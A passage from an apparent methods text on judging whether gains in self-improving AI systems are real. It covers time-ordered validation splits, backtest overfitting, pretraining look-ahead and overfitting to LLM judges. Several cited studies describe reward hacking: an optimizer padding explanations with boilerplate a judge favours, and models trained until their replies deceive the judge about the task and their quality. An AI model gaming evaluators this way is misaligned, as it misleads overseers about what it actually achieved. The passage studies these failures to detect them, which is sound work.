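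Self-updating made the predictions worse at all three model sizes. The loss rose by 3.01 nats more than in the control for the smallest model, 6.00 more for the middle one and 0.40 more for the largest. An extra 3 nats means the model gives the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would, on a geometric average. Over the first 16,000 tokens, the length used in earlier evaluations, the models with and without updates had performed similarly. A test much shorter than the period of use can therefore miss a failure in a learning procedure.

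The harm came mainly from feedback, with the model learning from text it had written after earlier updates. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the text and a separate model learned from it, over 98% of the extra loss disappeared at both sizes tested. In the self-updating runs, each update, on average, improved the model's predictions of the chunk it had just learned from but worsened its predictions of the next real passage. A good fit to the text an update was trained on is therefore a poor reason to keep the update.

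Luo and colleagues then tested each update before keeping it. They compared the model's loss with and without the update on a real passage that had played no part in producing it, and kept the update only if the loss didn't rise. For the smallest model, this check accepted 22 of 936 updates from generated text and reduced the final gap from 3.18 nats to 0.07, which is compatible with no harm. The check accepted most updates from a stream of real text (89 of 113), and the model ended up slightly better than one that kept them all.

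They also tried the method on agents that learn from their own actions. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they scored each task before the agent learned from it, as in prequential evaluation. In WebShop, a simulated online store, they turned off the agent's updates for the final test. The checks used validation tasks.

| | No updates | Every update kept | Only checked updates kept |
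|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, new tasks completed, smaller updates | 86.8% | 27.6% | 91.0% |
| ALFWorld, new tasks completed, larger updates | 86.8% | 18.7% | 90.0% |
| WebShop, fully correct purchases | 16.0% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| WebShop, average reward | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

At each update size in ALFWorld, two of the three runs that kept every update completed none of the 134 new tasks. The check prevented such collapses, but with only three runs per condition, it is unclear whether checked updates are better than no updates. In WebShop, the gain from checked updates over no updates is about four purchases out of 150, and some of the validation goals may have reappeared in the final test. The metric also belongs on the checklist. In WebShop, keeping every update gave the worst result on fully correct purchases but the best average reward, so a team that chose its metric after seeing the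 results could have recommended for or against keeping every update.

The check also requires many extra task attempts. In ALFWorld, the current and updated models each attempted 20 validation tasks for about every 25 tasks of actual work.

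## Validation periods and test periods in time-ordered data

The support assistant's developers split their 400 conversations at random, which is safe only if it doesn't matter when each conversation took place. Suppose a courier strike in March caused 60 of them. A random split puts about 30 in each set, so adding a sentence about the strike to the prompt raises the pass rate on both. The test score is then a fair estimate of how the assistant would perform on more conversations from the same months. But the company wants to know how it will perform in future months, when nobody will ask about the strike.

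The leak is larger when outcomes overlap. Suppose a controller forecasts, every trading day, a stock's return over the next 20 trading days. The outcomes of forecasts made one day apart share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is about 0.95. If the developers split the days at random into two halves, about three quarters of the test days have a validation day directly before or after them. A controller that had stored the validation outcomes could score very well on the test by copying the nearest one. Copying would be useless for a forecast made today, because nobody knows the outcomes of the neighboring days yet. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, made "never random splits" one of their rules after running hundreds of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrencies at live prices.

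In a *chronological split*, developers train on the earliest data, adapt the system in a later validation period, freeze it, and test it in a period after that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *M3FT* with a system that trades four cryptocurrency futures. They split 2,008 days of data, ending in July 2026, at May 18, 2024 and June 24, 2025, which put 60% of the days in training and 20% each in validation and testing. They chose checkpoints on validation performance alone. One of their comparison systems sorts market conditions into low, neutral and high, and they set the boundaries using only the training period. Boundaries computed from all 2,008 days would have leaked information about the test period into training.

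### Purging and embargo

When outcomes take time to arrive, splitting the data by forecast date can let test data into validation. Suppose developers adapt a stock-forecasting controller on 2011–2016 and test it on 2017–2025, the periods used in one published case, and each outcome is a return over 20 trading days. The outcome of a forecast made at the close on December 15, 2016 isn't known until January 17, 2017. Ten of its 20 daily returns fall in the test period, so a developer who uses this forecast to choose between versions is partly relying on test data.

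*Purging* removes every case whose outcome crosses the boundary between validation and test. The forecast made on December 1 is the last one whose outcome is complete by December 30, the final trading day of 2016, so the developers drop the 20 trading days from December 2 to December 30 from the validation data. They also need a similar gap between training and validation.

An *embargo* is an additional gap between the training and test data, meant to reduce dependence that purging misses. Markets that are turbulent in late December are often still turbulent in early January, so the developers might skip the first ten trading days of 2017 and begin the test on January 18. This is a precaution, since a forecaster in January may legitimately use December's prices. An embargo matters more in cross-validation, where some training data come after the test block. If the controller's inputs include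 a 60-day average price, a training case from two weeks after the block has test prices in its inputs, even though its outcome lies outside the block.

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) has a boundary without such a gap. A language model read news about 38 stocks and funds and turned it into numbers meant to predict returns over the next five days. Yang tried six prompts on data from January 2025 and checked the best one on data from February. The outcomes for the last five of January's 20 trading days end in February, so the two months overlap. The overlap should have made the February result more like January's, but the share of correct directions fell from 71% to 25%. Luck may explain much of the fall, because the counts may have been tiny. All six January percentages match fractions with a denominator of 11 or less (71.4% is 5/7, for example).

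### What one test period can show

The rest of Yang's experiment shows how much a result can depend on the period. Yang trained trading agents on 2023–2024, used the first half of 2025 for validation, then locked everything and tested once on the second half. The agents differed in what they saw besides prices. The scores are *Sharpe ratios*, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year:

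| Extra information | January–June 2025 (validation) | July–December 2025 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| News features | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| Both | −0.27 | 1.04 |

The price-only agent came first in validation and last in the test. Tariffs had shaken markets in the first half of the year, while the second half was calm. Yang's explanation is that news about single companies is a distraction when one shock moves every stock. That is plausible, but with five training runs per agent, none of the tested differences from the price-only agent was statistically significant. The length of the periods is also a problem. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) calculates that it takes 2.7 years of daily data to show with 95% confidence that a true Sharpe ratio is above zero if the observed ratio is 1, and 10.8 years if it is 0.5. Six months would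 be enough only if the observed ratio were at least about 2.3.

Every agent did better in the test than in validation, so the validation–test gap was negative. In time-ordered data, this gap mixes overfitting with the difference between the periods. Developers can separate the two to some extent by running an unchanged baseline through both periods and comparing the new version's lead over it in each. This comparison fails if the new version suits one kind of market better than another, as the news features may have done. A test in a calm half-year also doesn't measure how a controller handles a crash. For that, the test period has to contain at least one crash, and preferably several.

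### Days, positions and seeds

A long test period can still hold much less evidence than its number of rows suggests. The years 2017–2025 have about 2,260 trading days, so a controller that forecasts 100 stocks a day produces 226,000 rows. But only 113 twenty-day outcomes fit into that time without overlapping. Stocks also rise and fall together. If the errors on any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 stocks carry only as much information as

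100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

independent ones. This leaves about 370 independent observations. For a controller that gets the direction right 55% of the time, the standard error is then 2.6 points, not the 0.1 points that the usual formula gives for 226,000 rows. The 55% is less than two standard errors from a coin flip.

Barton and colleagues studied 6,400 positions that their agents closed over 47 days. Intervals that treated each position as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow, so the 6,400 positions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The agents opened about 136 positions a day on average, so a correlation of only 0.04 between positions from the same day would be enough to cause this. The researchers therefore treat the market day as the unit of analysis. Analyzed this way, none of their 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates or 9 groups of agents was clearly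 profitable. After checking which days each group had traded on, they also withdrew two earlier claims to have found a profitable group.

Checking a result repeatedly as days accumulate creates a different problem, because the conclusion can depend on when the checking stops. One reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the result was significant at the first and third looks but not at the second.

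In M3FT, Wang and colleagues trained each system with four random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. They ran every trained version through the same six 120-day test windows. The windows total 720 days but come from a test period of about 400 days, so they must overlap. The researchers treat each seed as one observation by averaging its six results, then compute the spread across the four averages.

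The best system returned 9.9% on average, and a comparable one without language models lost 7.5%. Results varied so much across seeds that the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, and with four seeds a 95% interval includes zero. Treating all 24 results as independent could have made the difference look far more certain. The interval accounts only for random variation in training. The runs from all four seeds traded over the same 400 days, so comparing them gives no evidence about how the system would do in a different market. That evidence depends on the number of independent market periods, and there was only one.

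### Backtest overfitting

A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. Because it is cheap to run, researchers can try thousands of strategies on the same few years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose a way to measure how unreliable the winner is. Their *probability of backtest overfitting*, or PBO, is the probability that the strategy with the best score on the data used for selection ranks below the median of all the strategies on other data. They estimate it as follows:

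1. Put the daily profits of all the strategies into a table, with one row per day and one column per strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, such as 16.
3. Use eight blocks for selection and the other eight for testing. Find the best strategy on the first half and its rank on the second.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
5. Report the share of these splits in which the selected strategy ranked below the median.

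In one demonstration, they generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 combinations of trading rules, such as buying on a certain day of the month. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% probability that the true ratio was below zero, but the PBO was 55%, so selection did no better than picking a strategy at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio was 1.54 and the PBO fell to 13%. The two Sharpe ratios were similar, so on their own they would have been a poor guide to which pattern was real.

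Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the winner's score instead. They start with the best Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce among N independent strategies with no skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The bracket approximates the expected largest of N normal draws, the quantity that was about 2.25 for the 50 equally good versions. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* is then

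DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)·SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns. The skewness γ₃ is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is above 3 when extreme returns are more common than under a bell curve. The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that the strategy beats the luck threshold.

A tutorial with code, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), includes an example with 100 strategies and 1,250 daily returns. The best annual Sharpe ratio is 2.5, V is 0.5, the skewness is −3 and the kurtosis is 10. The bracket comes to 2.53, so luck alone would be expected to produce an annual ratio of 0.707 × 2.53 = 1.79. The second formula needs daily figures, so we divide both ratios by √250 and get 0.158 and 0.113:

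DSR = Φ[(0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249 / √1.53] ≈ Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90

This deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) falls short of the usual 95% standard, even though a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years looks excellent. If the researcher had tried only ten strategies with the same variance, the DSR would be 0.99.

Both methods work better when a researcher tries a list of strategies than when each version is developed from the last. Bailey and colleagues say that a guided search should contribute only its final result to the table, not its intermediate steps. An optimizer that runs once for 50 rounds therefore supplies a single column, and there is nothing to rank it against. The deflated Sharpe ratio has a similar problem, because nobody knows what N should be when data are reused adaptively. A sealed test period is still the better check for a system improved step by step.

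Bailey and colleagues are skeptical of held-out tests in finance. They object that such a test ignores how many strategies the researcher tried, but this matters little when the test is used once on a frozen strategy. It is harder to answer their objection that any experienced researcher knows roughly how markets moved during the test years and may unintentionally build that knowledge into a strategy.

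### Look-ahead through pretraining

Language models have this problem on a much larger scale. Text up to 2025 probably includes accounts of the 2020 market crash, so a model trained on it may have learned how the validation and test periods turned out. Neither a clean split nor freezing the system prevents this contamination, because the information is already in the model's weights. The same applies to a language model that proposes new versions of a controller or judges its decisions.

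Recent measurements confirm that models can recall past outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports a measure of recall for Llama-3.3-70B that is clearly positive up to the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and falls to about zero in the following year. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a study in which models could recall exact index levels and returns from before their cutoff but none from after it. The survey also reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge did not work.

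How much look-ahead inflates results depends on the task and the model. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) isolated the effect by training twelve small models from scratch, each on data up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. A portfolio based on the ratings had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each headline was rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated them all. Look-ahead raised the ratio, but most of the performance remained without it. These models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize more.

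Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memory from existing models. As the model writes, their method runs it on two prompts, one containing the financial data and the other containing no data but encouraging the model to recall what happened. It then subtracts part of the second output from the first. On five large US stocks from 2010 to 2020, this cut one model's average return by 67.1%, the largest reduction among five models. Subtraction could also remove sound reasoning, but the three larger models' returns in 2025 hardly changed. This suggests that the method mostly removed memory. Across eleven models, rankings on the old data already agreed fairly well with rankings in 2025 (a correlation of 0.78), and the correction raised the correlation to 0.85. As with the image benchmarks, the old data predicted which model was best more reliably than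 how well it would do.

Testing only on events after the training cutoff avoids contamination. Yang's test largely met this condition, since the model that read the news was a July 2025 version and the test ran from July to December. But Li and colleagues call the choice of period a trap, because the years with plenty of data are contaminated and the clean period is usually too short. With one year of clean data, an observed Sharpe ratio must reach about 1.65 to give 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero. Developers can report both periods, using the long one to compare versions and the clean one to check whether the gain also appears there.

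### Separate days for searching, filtering and testing

Conclusions are easier to reach when every day brings a large amount of data and outcomes arrive quickly. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Coding*, had both advantages at Pinterest, where an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 improved an image-search model by editing its weights directly. Their measure was recall@10, the share of the items users engaged with that the model placed in its top ten. They gave different days different jobs:

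1. On *development days*, the agent inspects the model, tries edits and searches for better values.
2. On *filter days*, it measures the large effects again and discards any edit whose effect changes sign. These days have no other use.
3. On *held-out days*, the researchers evaluate the finished candidates and decide which to try on real users. These days never guide the agent's edits.

The agent remeasured some of the edits that had changed recall by more than a point, and 23% of them had the opposite effect on another day, so the filter was useful. The agent evaluated over 2,000 edit configurations and about 190,000 search candidates, so some overfitting to the development days was likely. For edits found by search, the gain shrank by an average of 4.5 points between the development day and the held-out days but remained positive. The best edit gained 15.7 points on the held-out days and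 13.8 on the worst of them. No split of the data would have exposed a shortcut in the measure itself. One edit raised recall by making many items' scores identical, because the evaluator counted ties in the model's favor. The researchers added a version of the measure that counts ties against the model.

The protocol keeps the held-out days separate but doesn't require them to come last, so it is a weaker check than a chronological split on whether results hold up as what users want slowly changes. Hou and colleagues also compared many candidates on the same held-out days, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out adaptive overfitting or biases shared across dates.

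Their live trial reduces both concerns because it used new days and real behavior. They tested each of six edited models on about 10 million users for roughly a week. Users in all six groups opened more of the images that the edited model supplied, but users in five groups saved fewer of those images, even though recall had risen on the held-out days. The researchers then changed the search's objective to favor saves, and three new edits raised the number of model-supplied images saved per user by 8.4% to 10.7%.

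## Overfitting to the judge is different from overfitting to the data

Testing on more held-out days would not have shown the Pinterest researchers that most groups of users would save fewer images, because the fault was in the measure. The same can happen when the measure is a judge. *Evaluator overfitting* is a rise in the judge's score, even on unseen data, without a matching rise in the quality the judge is supposed to measure. To find it, developers have to compare two measures on the same data, because the validation–test gap only compares two sets of data under one measure.

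Suppose another company tunes its support assistant against a judge. It then runs the old and new versions on both sets of conversations, and blind human raters also mark every reply pass or fail. The pass rates are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Tuning judge | Blind human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Validation conversations (seen) | 60% to 75% (+15) | 55% to 60% (+5) |
| Test conversations (unseen) | 60% to 70% (+10) | 55% to 58% (+3) |

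The company starts with the top left cell and wants to know the bottom right one. The gain shrinks from 15 points to 10 down the judge's column, so 5 points come from overfitting to the data, including selection bias. It shrinks from 10 points to 3 across the bottom row, so 7 points come from overfitting to the judge and the remaining 3 are real improvement.

This split doesn't use the top right cell. If the company moved across the table first and then down, it would count 10 points as fit to the judge and 2 as fit to the data. The two splits differ because some of the judge's mistakes affect only the scores on the validation conversations, but the real gain is 3 points either way.

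A team that freezes everything correctly but lets the tuning judge mark the test replies sees only the left column. It will discard the 5 points and report a gain of 10, which is 7 points too high. Wahi found nearly equal gains on training and test cases, but this result has the same limitation. A language model judged both sets, so the match is evidence against overfitting to the data but not against overfitting to the judge.

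*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In ordinary overfitting, the target is a score on a finite sample, and a larger sample makes that score a better target. But having a judge score more replies doesn't reduce its consistent mistakes.

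### How a judge's errors grow

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, the usual name for this problem in model training, is then growth in the average bias as optimization goes on.

The bias can grow during tuning. Suppose the company's judge passes every good reply but also passes some bad ones. On the test conversations, 55% of the old version's replies were good and the judge passed 60%, so it passed 5 of every 45 bad replies, or 11%. For the new version, 58% were good and the judge passed 70%, so it passed 12 of every 42 bad replies, or 29%. The judge hadn't changed, but each round of tuning kept the revisions that raised the score. A revision can raise the score by turning bad replies into good ones or into different bad replies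 that the judge passes. The second is often easier, and it can happen without any model deliberately trying to exploit the judge.

A biased judge does much less harm when nobody optimizes against it. If the judge had kept passing 11% of bad replies, the pass rate it measured would have risen from 60% to 62.7%, a gain of 2.7 points, which is close to the real gain of 3. Both pass rates would have been too high, but by almost the same amount.

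Noise is different again, because its errors favor no particular kind of reply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the gain in the score:

true gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

For the earlier 50 versions whose true accuracies differed, the two variances are 4 and 5.3, so the share is 0.43, consistent with the true gain of about 3 points out of 6.8. Noise makes the optimization less effective, but a higher score still means higher quality on average, and scoring the winner on fresh data removes the excess from its score. When the optimizer exploits the judge's errors, the excess remains on fresh data, and quality can fall while the score rises.

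Wahi describes an optimizer that found such an error by itself. It was improving the prompt of an agent that checks contracts, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

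Optimizers can exploit ordinary errors by the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies checked the same answers but had no influence on training. The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel judges rejected it. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the training judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related but different.

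These proportions barely changed during training, but the errors became more frequent with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. By the end it rejected 65%, so most of the apparent progress was false by the panel's standard.

### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect, using reward models. A reward model gives each answer a single score and is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked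 both the proxy's reward and the "true" reward from the large model.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. With best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, in which the model's weights change to earn more reward, it followed

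R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term produces the early gains, and the β term eventually outweighs it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would lose a third of the peak gain. The proxy reward keeps rising over this range.

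The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction on held-out data at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the "true" reward reached a higher peak before falling. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. The "true" reward also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure how that model's judgments differ from people's.

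More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization brings no more true gain and may bring a loss. If we take the formula literally, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

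The same rise and fall appears with language-model judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 questions from a different benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

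All of these questions were unseen, so overfitting to the data doesn't explain the divergence. Nor does a fixed bias in either judge, which would only shift a curve up or down. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. But the answers also became more uniform and formulaic, as we would expect if the model had learned shortcuts. Ignoring a random part of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

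*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to be harmless and used benchmarks with fixed answers as a second measure. A weak reward model often preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by over ten points. The trade-off was milder with stronger judges. The benchmarks show damage that the judge missed, but they don't measure harmlessness, so they can't show how much of the judged gain was false.

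### High scores for deceptive replies

A stronger judge might seem to be the solution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, which writes out its reasoning before it scores a reply from 0 to 9. The experiment had three stages:

1. The reference judge scored replies to a wide range of requests, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
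2. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores. The *non-reasoning judges* learned to give a score directly. The *reasoning judges* also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.
3. The researchers trained three language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the tuning judge and the reference judge scored each model's replies to 1,000 held-out prompts.

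On the held-out prompts, most models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the tuning judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell steeply. A team that looked only at the tuning judge's scores would have thought the training an almost complete success. With larger tuning judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

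With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the models again came close to the maximum score from the tuning judge. This time the reference judge's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read 100 replies from one of the best-scoring models and found the same deceptive strategy throughout. The replies avoided the user's task and included text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the reply was. The researchers changed the reference judge's instructions several times to catch this, without success.

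The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time. The deceptive model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. Another version, trained against a judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The models trained from the two Qwen starting points did worse, so the strategy doesn't always transfer this well.

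A second judge therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table only as far as its errors differ from the first judge's. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends reporting final results with a different judge from the one used for the updates, such as a more capable model or the same model with a different rubric. This is better than reusing the tuning judge, and it would have revealed the problem with the non-reasoning judges here. But GPT-4.1 still preferred the deceptive replies, even though it had played no part in the training. Ordinary readers would probably have noticed at once that the replies didn't do what the user had asked, although the study has no systematic human ratings to confirm this.

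### Why agreement with labels was a poor guide

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with trusted labels on a fixed set of replies. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 examples, using the reference judge's scores as labels and a scale on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
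| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning to imitate | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In this table, the judge with the highest agreement led to a reversal, while the judge with the lowest agreement didn't. Where the reference score kept rising, the rise may have come from deceptive replies, so high agreement didn't predict good replies in either group.

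One reason is that the labeled replies come from before the optimization. In the support example, the judge was wrong about 5% of the old version's test replies and 12% of the new version's. A company that had checked the judge only on old replies would still have believed it was 95% accurate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the labeled replies also came from other models, before any model had been trained against the judges.

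A judge's average agreement with the labels can also hide rare errors that optimization makes common. If the judge overrates an unusual kind of reply that makes up one in a thousand labeled examples, the error hardly affects the average, but a model optimized against the judge can learn to write every reply that way.

A judge's overall agreement with reference labels can mislead even when the judge makes only a single choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Some prompts get good replies from every model, and recognizing those prompts raises the overall correlation without helping the judge choose between replies. Picking the highest-scoring reply achieved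 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

Landesberg's judge gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs, which caused much of the trouble. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare the replies directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Scoring too coarsely is a different problem from evaluator overfitting, and direct comparison partly fixes it. An ordinary agreement check can miss both problems.

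### Feedback from a judge that lacks key material

Many loops pass on a judge's written criticism as well as its score. If the judge lacks information it needs, that criticism can do harm even when nobody selects replies by score. Suppose the support company's judge sees a customer's message and the reply but not the refund policy. It may well criticize the assistant for correctly refusing a refund, and an assistant that follows the criticism will promise refunds the policy doesn't allow.

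In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the damage by having a model write answers, receive feedback and revise once, then scoring the results without a judge. On the instruction-following test, a program checked requirements such as length and format. The uninformed judge saw only the response on instruction following and arithmetic, while on question answering it also saw the question but not the source text.

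| | Instruction following (requirements met) | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from the uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After being told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After perfectly accurate feedback | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the uninformed judge's feedback led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had met. When the model was only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had criticized the response on over half of the 331, even though the response already met them. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

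A judge that can't see the task at all is an extreme case, so another test used one that saw the user's request but not the specific requirements. Its feedback still lowered the result by 8 points. On question answering, the uninformed judge was not clearly more harmful than simply asking for a revision, and on arithmetic its effect could be due to chance.

Judges from a second model family gave clearer evidence that the missing material was the cause. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged without the material, its feedback again lowered the results on all three tests, though only slightly on arithmetic. When it had the material, its feedback raised them by 7, 16 and 6 points.

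### The case for judge-driven search

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge can guide a search successfully if it has specific questions to answer. Their system first breaks a request into separate requirements, such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" One model then writes four solutions. A stronger model marks whether each solution meets each requirement and explains the failures, and the first model revises the better solutions. The process runs for three rounds.

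On DevAI, a set of software projects, the final programs met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. The system's first attempts met 48.5%, so the search added about 13 points. On the harder half of InfoBench, which tests complex instructions, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95%. The judge's explanations also helped. On a chart-drawing test, the average score fell from 59.9 to 54.3 when the writer received only numbers without explanations.

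These results show that the search can satisfy a judge, but they are weaker evidence of real quality. On at least two of the four benchmarks, the judge agent also gave the final scores. On DevAI, the share of requirements met rose over the three rounds, but the share of projects solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. Those percentages match two projects and one project out of 55, so the drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that more projects were solved completely.

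Mahmoud and colleagues provide better evidence because they used outside measures to compare training with a weak judge and a strong one. With the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, the training score and the panel's score rose together, and the share of new credit that the panel unanimously rejected did not trend upward. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

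But the strong judge could only apply the criteria it was given. When capable judges compared the replies without a list of criteria, they preferred the original model to the trained one. They found the trained model's replies more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded replies for including some piece of content, which may have encouraged longer replies with more claims.

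Tuning against a judge often brings real gains at first, as the early part of the reward curves shows, but it is hard to know when those gains have stopped. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or right next to the final checkpoint, even in the two weak-judge runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

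## How to test whether a judged gain is real

The tuning judge's score can't show when real gains have stopped, so developers need other measurements. They can change the data, the judge or the way the system was improved, and check whether the gain remains after each one.

### New data with the same judge

The easiest check is to run the old and new versions on unseen cases and score both with the judge used for tuning. This removes selection bias and exposes overfitting to the validation cases.

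Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did this with an agent that searches news articles and writes reports with citations. The optimizer GEPA rewrote two of the agent's prompts. A report scored 0 if its answer was wrong. Otherwise it scored up to 1, depending on whether the cited links existed, the pages were relevant and supported the claims, and the citations were numbered properly. Language models judged relevance and support.

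The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set. The average reward rose by 0.202 on validation tasks but only by 0.079 on test tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more optimization runs gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

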